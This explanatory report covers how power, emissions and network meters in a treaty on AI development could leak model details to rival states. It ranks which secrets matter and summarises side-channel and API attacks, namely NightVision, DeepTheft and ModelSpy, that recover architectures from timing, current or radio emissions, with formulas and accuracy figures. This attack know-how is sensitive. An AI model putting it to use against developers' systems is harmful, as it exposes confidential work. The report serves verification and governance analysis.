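# What treaty power and network meters could reveal about AI models

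## What treaty meters would measure in an AI data center

A treaty meter is an instrument that an international agreement on artificial intelligence would place in a data center to measure electrical power, electromagnetic emissions or network traffic. If two rival states agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, each will want evidence that the other is complying. The chips that do the training give off physical traces that an outsider can record without trusting the data center's own software. But those traces also depend on the model and how its developer trains it, so a rival with the record might work out the model's size, internal design or training schedule, or how efficiently the developer uses computation. Leakage is the disclosure of such information, which the agreement did not set out to reveal. The operator (some papers say "prover") is the company or state that runs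 the monitored data center, and the verifier is the party that checks on it.

No treaty of this kind is in force, and the United States and China have so far only held talks. In September 2026 they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In late November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military AI decisions, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

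The instruments, too, exist mainly as proposals and laboratory set-ups. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four included off-chip verification, which uses devices separate from the AI chips. One draft agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require registration of any cluster with at least roughly the power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or two ordinary servers, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches it surveyed needed years of research before use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data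 center computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### What an accelerator does during training

An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does most of the arithmetic in AI. A model consists of an architecture (its layers, their types and their dimensions) and of the weights, the learned numbers that fill it. Training repeats one short cycle, an iteration, over and over:

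1. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of training examples through the model and measure how far its predictions miss.
2. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers and compute how a small change in each weight would alter that error. The results are the gradients.
3. The accelerators exchange their gradients, so that all of them hold the same combined result.
4. An optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into adjustments, updates the weights, and the next batch begins.

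The first two steps draw a lot of power, and the exchange draws less because the arithmetic units are mostly idle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the result as a two-phase cycle that repeats about once a second. In the paper's model of a data center, this iteration cadence lies between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), and the high-power phase fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. The paper analyzes records generated by that model, not meter readings from a working multi-GPU facility, but the swing also occurs in practice, and data center and grid operators already treat it as an engineering problem. It remains visible at the scale of a building because all the accelerators in a run are synchronized, and each iteration ends only when the slowest one finishes. The cadence would interest a rival because it varies with the size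 of the AI model, the size of the batch, the way the developer divides the work among chips, and the network and hardware.

Measurements taken closer to the chip reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a single Nvidia H200 and found that the optimizer update made training stand out most. They expect memory speed to limit this step, which would make it electrically quieter than the rest of training.

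Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. The accelerator first processes the user's prompt in a short, high-power burst, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues represent the power draw as irregular fluctuation.

Agreements usually express the amount of training in FLOP, or floating-point operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses this count as a simple but imperfect measure of the computation that went into a model. An accelerator's specifications give its peak rate, which is 989 trillion operations per second for an H100 at 16-bit precision. The peak depends on the number format. Nvidia's older A100 reaches 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion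 on 8-bit integers. This difference matters in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) because a power meter cannot show which format a chip is using.

Chips doing real work run below their peak speed, and the share of the peak they reach is called utilization. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, with about 50 percent common in training. An H100 at 50 percent utilization performs roughly 500 trillion operations per second. Training programs often recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, so the chip executes more operations than the model requires, and these extra operations also use energy.

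### The instruments, from far to near

The table orders the candidate instruments roughly by their distance from the arithmetic.

| Instrument | What one reading covers | Typical rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | A whole site, cooling included | One reading every 15 minutes or every hour | Parshall |
| Facility or rack meter | A building, or one cabinet of servers | About 10 readings per second | Kimpson and colleagues |
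| Probe on a supply cable | Current into one accelerator | 10 million readings per second | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Antenna | Emissions from equipment nearby | Depends on the receiver | |
| Network tap at the perimeter | Traffic into and out of a cluster | Low, if the agreement caps bandwidth | Scher and Thiergart |
| Network tap between servers | Data that servers exchange | About 100 gigabytes per second | Baker and colleagues |
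| Network tap between chips | Data that accelerators exchange with each other or with memory | Terabytes per second | Baker and colleagues |

Even the slowest of these measurements can indicate how many chips a site could hold. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its server also powers processors, memory and fans. Parshall puts the total at about 1 kilowatt per accelerator in practice, or 1.6 with cooling, so a site that averages 32 megawatts could hold about 20,000 H100s. This estimate requires only a monthly electricity bill and a guess at the chip type.

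A verifier could clamp facility and rack meters onto the input cables of existing buildings, which is a practical advantage. But the power supplies and distribution equipment between the meters and the computing hardware may smooth the signal, and the meters measure only the combined power of everything downstream.

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that responds to the changing magnetic field of the current inside it. Gargiulo and Kulp took five-second recordings with about 50 million readings each. The coil captures fast detail, but unlike a utility meter it cannot by itself measure total energy, because it does not respond to steady current and its range starts at 34 Hz. It also picks up frequencies well above 20,000 Hz, though most of what distinguished AI workloads in those recordings lay below about that level. Accelerators also report their own power draw, up to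 tens of times per second, but the operator's software handles those figures and could forge or replay them, so a verifier who distrusts the operator has to bring a separate device.

An antenna does not have to touch the cable. Similar proposals would place microphones and thermal cameras beside the rack, but these have so far received less attention as treaty instruments than power measurement has.

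Unlike everything above them in the table, network taps can copy the data. A power meter, for example, registers only a by-product of the computation. Baker and colleagues propose that taps log random samples of the traffic between chips, including the small programs, or kernels, that the accelerators run. They would sample because a tap recording 100 gigabytes per second fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would also require changes to proprietary connections and to memory that manufacturers package together with the processor. Taps at the perimeter are much easier to engineer, and Scher and Thiergart see a use for them in an agreement that restricts outside bandwidth so tightly that a group of, say, 128 chips could still send out text but could not join a larger training run elsewhere.

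### Sampling and averaging

A side channel is a physical or timing by-product of a computation that carries information about that computation. Examples include power draw, heat, noise, and the sizes and times of encrypted messages. How much a side channel reveals depends partly on the meter's sampling rate, which is the number of readings it takes per second, and its integration window, which is the time over which it averages each reading.

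If a training run has a cadence of 0.9 Hz, its power rises and falls once every 1.11 seconds. A meter can accurately track a regular oscillation only up to half its sampling rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. A meter that takes one reading per second has a limit of 0.5 Hz, so this run is too fast for it. Its readings show a false, slower wave of 0.1 Hz, an effect called aliasing, because each reading comes nine-tenths of a cycle after the previous one and so lands a tenth of a cycle earlier in the pattern.

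Slow sampling alone only partly hides the training cadence, because the false wave still has a definite frequency. Someone reading the meter who knows that training cadences usually lie between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz can narrow the true value to 0.9 or 1.1 Hz.

Averaging does remove the signal. A window of τ seconds multiplies the size of an oscillation at frequency *f* by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|.$$

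Suppose a training run makes a building's power swing by 10 megawatts in a smooth wave at 0.9 Hz. If each meter reading is averaged over half a second, about 7 megawatts of the swing remain in the readings. Averaging over one second leaves about 1.1 megawatts, and averaging over 15 minutes leaves at most 4 kilowatts, far too little to detect among the ordinary variations of a large site. Averaging doesn't change the mean power, so the meter still records total energy however long the window. For these reasons, the minimum meter that Kimpson and colleagues specify for detecting training takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

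Fast instruments also have a Nyquist limit. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) sampled a probe 199,808 times per second, which puts the limit near 100,000 Hz. No filter removed faster signals before sampling, so they would be aliased, meaning they would appear in the recording as lower frequencies. Aliasing added at most 0.32 percent to the recording's variance during training, but on an idle chip the aliased signal could be 13 times as large as the genuine one.

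### What a verifier would do with the readings

Baker and colleagues describe the most detailed scheme for using such instruments. It has six layers of verification: security features inside the AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could support an agreement on its own if fully developed. The taps and sensors appeal to them because states could add some versions to existing data centers, and because a simple separate device is easier to secure than an AI chip built for speed.

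The analog sensors are for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares its workloads, and the verifier checks the declarations by re-running random portions. The verifier then uses the sensors to check whether the declared work adds up to roughly all the computation that took place. Baker and colleagues outline several ways to make this comparison, which require very different records. In one, the verifier counts the hours during which chips were active and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. An electricity meter on each server would be enough for that. In a second, the verifier converts energy into operations, which requires knowing how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy. In the most demanding, the verifier compares the detailed pattern of power over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, which requires the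 kind of record a rival would most like to have. How well any of these checks works in practice has to be judged from the experiments on power records.

The verifier would use samples of traffic from network taps to try to confirm that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this analysis an unsolved problem. The analysis also fails on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the keys with a computer that both sides trust.

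Finer measurement tends to narrow the error bars but needs more equipment, and more sophisticated equipment. A few standard meters can cover a building, but the verifier must then estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network gear, and each estimate adds error. Metering each chip avoids most of that guesswork but requires a device between every accelerator and its power supply, which means thousands in a single data center and potentially millions across an agreement. One sensor per rack would be a compromise, with larger errors than metering each chip. Coarser metering also costs less and better preserves secrecy.

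### Who reads the data

An instrument can be harmless or damaging depending on who receives its readings. Exposure is greatest when the rival state is the verifier and receives the raw readings. The rival can then study any detail the instrument resolves, and can reanalyze stored recordings years later with better methods. Much of the experimental work assumes something close to this arrangement. In Kimpson's set-up, for example, the verifier owns the probe and holds both the full recording and the operator's declaration.

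Alternatively, a computer that both sides trust could analyze the readings and release only an answer, such as "consistent with the declaration". Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" for this. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, and the operator would control what information leaves the room. The mutually verified data center that Harack and colleagues recommend would work similarly. The only information leaked would be the answers and whatever could be inferred from a long series of them. But no one has yet built such a facility for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters as an open challenge. Nuclear inspectors already use a simpler version of the idea when they read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner looks on.

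A rival may also obtain raw readings that the agreement does not entitle it to. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a sensor or tap could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest simple, open designs that all parties vet, physical scans of the devices, dismantling of a random sample, and limits on what each device can transmit. If those measures fail, the treaty's reporting schedule offers no protection, because a meter that reports one average per hour may sample thousands of times per second internally, and whoever compromised it could read the fast record. Some of this risk exists without a treaty. Wasil and colleagues list grid data obtained through espionage among the ways to monitor a foreign data center, so a treaty meter adds risk only to the extent that it leaks more than a rival could already obtain.

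## Which details of AI development are worth keeping secret

A meter in a data center always records something about the work inside. The record does the operator little harm unless it reveals a detail that is secret, that a rival could use, and that the rival has no easier way to get. Whether a meter reveals such a detail depends on the instrument and has to be tested by experiment.

Information theory can express leakage precisely, as a gain over what the rival already knew:

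$$\text{leakage} = H(X \mid K) - H(X \mid K, M).$$

Here *X* is the detail, *M* is the meter's record, and *K* is everything the rival knows without that record. *H* is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. Suppose a rival considers 16 possible layer counts for a model equally likely, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. A record that narrows the list to four possibilities leaks 2 bits. If the rival had already reached the same four by querying the model over the internet, the record leaks nothing.

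The treaty itself adds to *K*. A treaty that caps training computation would probably require operators to declare how much they use, so a reading that only confirms the declared total is not a leak. The formula also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. One bit, such as whether a large training run failed last week, could be worth more to a rival than ten bits about the widths of a model's layers.

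### What rivals can already learn

Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, which also reveals the architecture. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters in 126 layers. Its hidden dimension, the number of values that represent each token as it passes between layers, is 16,384. Meta also reported the computation used in training (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and the utilization (38 to 43 percent). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is about as detailed. Neither company released its training data.

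Most commercial developers don't publish their models' architectures, but customers can estimate parts of them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called NightVision that estimates a model's hidden dimension, number of layers and number of parameters. The attack needs only an API, the interface through which customers' software sends prompts to a model.

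The attack on the hidden dimension exploits the last step of the model's arithmetic. To produce the next token, the model multiplies a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the hidden dimension, by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be more than 100,000 scores, but they all come from *d* numbers, so they can vary in at most *d* independent ways. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can find *d* by counting those ways. Two research groups did this in 2024, using an API setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Major providers responded by removing or restricting the setting.

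NightVision needs only the probability of each token the model generates. The attacker sends up to about 20,000 prompts, containing things like mixed alphabets, emoji and Braille, that cause the model to spread its probability across many possible next tokens. The attacker repeats each prompt up to a million times to collect a wide range of tokens, keeps those that appeared under every retained prompt, arranges their probabilities in a table, and estimates how many independent patterns the table contains.

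The number of layers comes from timing. If the prompt is long and the answer short, nearly all the delay comes from processing the prompt, and Ellis and colleagues model it as

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha,$$

where *L* is the number of layers and *ℓ* is the length of the prompt. They fit *α* and *β* on open models with published dimensions, then solve for *L*. To get the parameter count, they assume that the target resembles Meta's Llama models. With their default proportions and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the count is about

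$$P \approx 2Vd + 13Ld^2.$$

For the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, this gives 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct.

Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23 percent on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10 percent for twelve. Errors carried over into the later steps. For models above roughly 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 25 percent for the number of layers and 65 percent for the parameter count. With a true count of one trillion, a 65 percent error would give an estimate of 350 billion or 1.65 trillion. For smaller models, errors in both the layer and parameter counts often exceeded 100 percent.

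The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, which a government could easily afford. But the largest attacks involved some 20 billion requests, which a provider might well notice. It's also unclear how well the method would work on the biggest commercial models. The largest hidden dimension in the tests was 4,096, a quarter of the size used in Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, and the timing step has not been tested across different serving systems.

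If a treaty meter's power record revealed the size of a released model to within a factor of two, a rival would learn little that it couldn't find out as a customer using NightVision. But NightVision only works on models that the attacker can query, so a meter could reveal more about a model that has no public API because it is still in training or used only internally.

Total computation is hard to hide from a determined outsider. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of large AI sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment, along with permits and company announcements. That capacity, like an electricity bill, gives a rough chip count. Spending on chips and cloud services provides a separate check, and Wasil and colleagues include financial intelligence among the methods that need no cooperation from the monitored state. These sources show how much computation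 a company could do, but much less about how it divides that computation among training runs, experiments and customers.

### What laboratories withhold

From August to October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hosted staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They were assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let them look at internal data and then decided what they could publish. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed them. The list included measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. It also included how much computation went into each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

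Anthropic could redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main categories METR could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

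METR could publish much of the rest, including its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and its finding that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The published chart included scores for internal models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR placed unreleased models on its timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. So Anthropic was willing to disclose roughly how capable its models were and when staff got them, but it was much more protective of the details that would explain the improvement.

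A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), calling the material "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it with the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

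A company has reasons besides competition to keep its internal data private, and no outsider can check whether the redacted figures would really help a competitor. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it. But refusing a parliamentary committee is politically damaging, and Anthropic's willingness to do it anyway suggests that the company does value these details. They are much more specific than anything a power meter would record directly. A meter threatens their secrecy only if a rival can infer something similar from power readings, for example by combining a record of computation with a model's test scores to estimate algorithmic efficiency.

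### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Security proposals have often focused on model weights, because anyone who steals them gets a finished model without paying to train it. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, suggest that the United States might not need an international agreement if it could keep its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put more emphasis on methods. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said that some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay Amodei published two months earlier, offers a way to estimate the value of such a secret. It calls improvements "compute multipliers" because each lets a developer get the same result from less computation. Most multiply efficiency by about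 1.2, some by about 2, and a few by as much as 10. Amodei guessed that together they made training about four times as efficient each year. At that pace, a secret that doubles efficiency represents half a year of progress, and one that multiplies it by 1.2 represents about seven weeks. These figures are one executive's guesses and predate the recent acceleration. If progress is now faster, each secret goes out of date sooner.

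The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up two terabytes, and a thief needs nearly all of them. A method might fit in a sentence, so it could more plausibly leak through a narrow channel such as a power meter, provided that it affects power consumption in a recognizable way. Many methods don't, such as a better filter for training data, which may leave the power draw unchanged.

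Whether it is worse to lose a model's weights or the methods used to develop it depends on which rival gets them. A state with few advanced chips would gain most from the weights, because it would struggle to do the training run itself. A state with plenty of chips might prefer the methods, because it could also use them for its next model.

### How much a small hint is worth

Architecture and size arguably deserve little protection. Most large language models are variations on the same published design. Their blocks are similar enough that a single timing formula fits most models above about 3 billion parameters, which is partly why NightVision works. A developer that already builds such models learns little from knowing that a competitor chose 96 layers instead of 80, because it has to pick dimensions that suit its own chips and budget.

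The opposing argument is that learning a competitor's design choices can spare a developer expensive experiments. Nobody can repeat the largest training runs dozens of times to compare designs, so a well-funded competitor's commitment to a design is evidence that it works at scale. If a developer is considering eight designs that would each cost $5 million to test, a leak that rules out six saves $30 million, even if it doesn't explain the competitor's choice.

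When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and an account of the training. DeepSeek may already have been working in this direction, so it's hard to say how much the announcement helped. But four months is a short time for such an important method to stay secret, and a competitor could have learned from the announcement alone which general approach to pursue.

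I think the first argument is right about dimensions within a familiar design, and the second about departures from it. The Qwen 3.5 models in the NightVision tests needed a different timing fit from the rest. Their design was public, but if a closed model behaved unexpectedly, competitors would know there was something to investigate. A power record showing a developer moving most of its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning would be a similar hint, and probably more useful than the number of layers.

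### Ranking the secrets

The table ranks eight kinds of detail by how much harm a leak would do, regardless of whether a meter could cause the leak. The lifetimes are rough judgments.

| Detail | What a rival gains | How long it stays valuable | Other ways to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working model without the cost of training | Until better models are widely available, often about a year | Hacking, insiders; partial imitation from the model's answers |
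| Training methods | More capability from the same chips, in later models too | Months to a few years | Departing staff, espionage, published papers, independent discovery |
| Data recipes | Better training data and fewer failed experiments | Months to a few years | Departing staff, data suppliers, partial accounts in open developers' reports |
| Run schedule and release timing | Warning of a new model, and signs of delay or failure | Weeks to months, until release | Insiders, press reports |
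| Architecture | Evidence that a design works at scale | Months if unusual; little value if standard | Open models, API attacks |
| Utilization | A benchmark for its own engineering, and an input to efficiency estimates | Months, until the hardware or software changes | Open developers' reports, typical values |
| Parameter count | A rough idea of running costs | Until the next model | API attacks, prices, tests of obscure knowledge |
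| Total computation | The scale of the other side's effort | Years, but with little surprise | Satellite images, company accounts, treaty declarations |

Ellis and colleagues describe tests of obscure knowledge from Li (2026). A model has to store rare facts in its parameters, so the number of these facts it gets right is a guide to its size. The tests need only text from the API.

Schedules deserve more attention from treaty designers than their place in the middle of the table might suggest. Before a release, a rival has few reliable ways to learn when a large training run began, whether it stopped early, or when the chips were switched to other work. Even a slow meter might detect these events, because each involves a big change in activity over days or weeks. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", but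 a system could protect all three and still reveal the schedule.

### Data centers that also do military work

The ranking changes if a data center serves both military and civilian users. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Cloud companies usually keep classified work in separate facilities, but a site can still mix commercial work with less sensitive government work. A meter on the whole building would measure both.

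For a military user, the most sensitive fact may be when the chips are busy. If analysts run far more queries than usual in the hours before an operation, a rival could take the rise in power use as a warning. The timing might need to stay secret for only a day, but revealing it could lead to deaths, and the rival may have no other way to learn it. Hourly averages would hide every detail of a model's architecture but could still show an unusually busy night. The rival would have to separate the military load from the building's other power use, which would be difficult at a large commercial site and much easier at one where the military is the main customer.

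Exempting the military part of a site would protect its secrets, but the operator could then train a forbidden model there. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This would exclude most small military tasks, but a shared meter would still record them. Secrecy and verification conflict more if the agreement restricts military AI, because the verifier would then need to know about the activity the operator wants to hide.

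Separate power feeds would let the verifier meter the civilian halls closely and apply different rules to the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for those rules. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. For a military hall, the state might release energy totals after a delay of, say, three months. By then most operations would be over, and the totals would still show whether the hall had used enough energy for a large training run. The drawback is that a violator would have three months before anyone saw the evidence.

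## Recovering a model's architecture from the signals of a single chip

An accelerator runs a neural network as a sequence of steps that use the chip in different ways. Multiplying large matrices keeps most of the arithmetic units busy, so the chip draws a lot of power. Normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, needs little arithmetic but moves a lot of data to and from memory. An activation function, which applies one simple formula to every number, finishes quickly. Someone with a fast enough recording of the chip's current or emissions can often tell these steps apart, and their order and duration reveal much of the architecture.

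### Why layers leave a trace

The accelerator carries out each step as one or more kernels. A step usually needs the previous step's results, so the chip waits for every part of one step to finish before it starts the next. During that brief wait most of the chip is idle, and its power drops sharply. The recording therefore consists of segments separated by dips.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on Nvidia GPUs. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but hardly at all on the data's values. So a recording that reveals the architecture may contain very little information about the weights. Researchers try to extract those by other methods, such as the ones in *Kraken* (2026).

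A larger batch of data occupies more of the chip, which makes each segment taller and the dips easier to see. Once the whole chip is busy, an even larger batch makes the segments longer instead.

Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, used the segments to estimate the layers' dimensions. They found that a segment grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations in its step. For a fully connected layer, in which every input affects every output, that number is

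$$O = F_{\text{in}} \times F_{\text{out}} \times b,$$

where the two *F*s are the numbers of inputs and outputs and *b* is the batch size. Suppose an attacker has sent the model a batch of 64 images and has already worked out that the previous layer produces 1,024 numbers per image. If the segment implies about 134 million operations, the layer has about 2,045 outputs. Designers usually choose powers of two, so the true number is probably 2,048. The attacker can then use 2,048 as the number of inputs to the next layer. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, have a longer formula that includes the sizes of the filters and the image, but the attacker solves it for the number of filters in the same way.

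Since the output of each layer has to fit the input of the next, an attacker can also correct errors. Maia and colleagues first estimated every dimension separately, then looked for the whole numbers *x* that obeyed all the rules while staying as close as possible to the first estimates *x*\*:

$$\min_{x} \sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2.$$

If the first estimates are 510 outputs for one layer and 514 inputs for the next, the best consistent answer is 512 for both.

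Large language models repeat nearly identical layers, so counting the repetitions gives the depth. The width takes more work. By the rule of thumb that NightVision uses, a layer with hidden dimension *d* has about 13*d*² parameters, and processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. If a chip achieves *R* operations per second and processes *n* tokens together, each layer lasts about

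$$t \approx \frac{26\,n\,d^2}{R},$$

leaving out the part of the work that grows with the length of the text. For the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8,192 tokens on an H100 running at 500 trillion operations per second, this comes to 7 milliseconds. A probe that takes 10 million readings per second would collect about 70,000 readings in that time, while a facility meter that takes ten readings per second would miss most layers entirely.

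To get *d* from *t*, a rival also needs *n* and *R*. If the rival's guess for *n* is a quarter of the true value, the estimate of *d* will be double the true value. Attackers in several of the experiments submitted the inputs themselves, so they knew the batch size. Someone reading a treaty meter would have to guess it or find it in the operator's declaration.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were among the first to recover a network's architecture from its physical signals (*CSI Neural Network*, 2018). They took power and electromagnetic measurements of small networks running on two microcontrollers, the simple processors inside household devices. From these they recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation functions and the weights. A microcontroller does multiplications one after another, so the recordings showed individual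 neurons as well as layers.

A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, so its signals reveal a network's layers but not its individual neurons. Maia and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 readings per second. They recorded 500 networks of known structure and used the recordings to train a program to label the step the chip is performing at each moment. When tested on 64 other networks, some with 101 layers, the program recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40. On average, correcting its answer took about 12 edits per 100 steps.

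The method depended on practice recordings from similar hardware. When Maia and colleagues trained it on five GPUs and tested it on a sixth, accuracy ranged from 61 percent for an older chip to 94 percent for one much like the others. A small batch weakened the signal, and other work on the same GPU could mask it completely once that work used 45 to 50 percent of the chip.

A treaty probe could capture at least as much detail as the $3 sensor. The coil that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around an H200's supply cable works on the same principle and samples about 200 times as fast.

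Instead of a sensor, Gao and colleagues used the energy readings that an Intel processor reports to its own software 1,000 times per second. They trained a program on recordings of 10,000 image networks. For 1,152 architectures that were not in its training data, the layer sequences it recovered were 99.75 percent similar to the true ones. Gao's team also tested the segmentation method of Maia and colleagues on their own slower recordings, with 500 training networks for each method. It scored 54 percent, compared with 96 percent for their own method. Better analysis alone recovered most of the structure that the other method missed, so a rival who stores treaty recordings can expect to learn more from them later.

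But 1,000 readings per second was slow only compared with other experiments. The processor was an ordinary workstation chip working through batches of 64 to 256 images, and the average segment contained 1,024 readings, or about a second of data. A meter with the same rate would get seven readings per layer on the H100 in the example above. The number of readings per layer matters more than the number per second, and it falls as chips get faster.

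### Choosing from a list or reconstructing an unknown design

Some experiments attempt closed-set identification, the easier task of matching a recording to one of a few known models. For example, in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known image networks on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and assumed that the attacker knew the network was one of these. Different families of networks produced differently shaped recordings. Within a family, the shapes were alike, but larger versions took longer to run, so the running time identified the version.

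If all 15 candidates are equally likely, the right answer gives 3.9 bits of information. Reconstruction can give much more. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network of 100 layers with five possible types of layer could take about 10⁷⁰ forms, which is 232 bits. Real designs are far more regular, so an informed rival would start with much less uncertainty. Still, 95 percent accuracy in choosing among 15 candidates isn't comparable to 95 percent accuracy in reconstruction.

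A program for closed-set identification also cannot describe a new architecture. If a developer invents one, the program will match it to the most similar model on the list. At best, the rival could infer from a poor match that the developer is doing something unusual.

### ModelSpy

In 2026 Xiao and colleagues presented ModelSpy, which reconstructs architectures from radio emissions picked up several meters away. A GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves. When the chip reads or writes memory, the strength of these waves changes, much as the sound in an AM broadcast changes the strength of the station's carrier wave:

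$$s_{\text{received}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \cdot s_{\text{network}}(t).$$

Each type of layer uses memory in its own pattern, so the strength of the received signal follows the sequence of layers. *CLAIRVOYANCE*, by Liang, Zhan and colleagues, had already used the signal from the memory clock of an Nvidia RTX 2080 in this way, partly by recognizing the shapes of segments of that signal. Xiao and colleagues automated the analysis and tested it on many more networks.

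The researchers used an antenna to record signals around 5 GHz, taking 8 million samples per second. Software then removed noise and reduced the recording to 10,000 readings per second. A neural network labeled each reading with a layer type and estimated the layer's dimensions, such as filter size or the number of attention heads (the parts of a language model's layer that relate tokens to each other).

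Training such a program takes many labeled examples, and radio recordings are laborious to label. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained it mostly on records of memory activity, which Nvidia's software can log and label automatically. Of their 141,000 inference trials, 115,000 provided memory records. Another 13,000 provided radio recordings for further training, and the last 13,000 were for testing. The test trials covered 260 architectures absent from the training data, on five consumer GPUs.

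ModelSpy labeled 97.6 percent of the readings correctly and got 94.0 percent of the layer dimensions right. The first figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the reconstruction, because long layers contribute more readings than short ones. Correcting the reconstructed layers took an average of 14 edits per 100 layers. The rate was 9 for variants of BERT, an early language model, and 20 for a ResNet with 101 layers, which finishes in about a tenth of a second and so yields only about ten readings per layer.

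These results came from an antenna one meter from the computer. In a separate test on one GPU, accuracy at five meters was about 87 percent for labeling and 82 percent for dimensions. Xiao and colleagues consider the attack effective up to six meters. At seven meters, labeling accuracy was 42 percent. A concrete wall lowered the accuracy for dimensions only slightly, from 88 to 86 percent.

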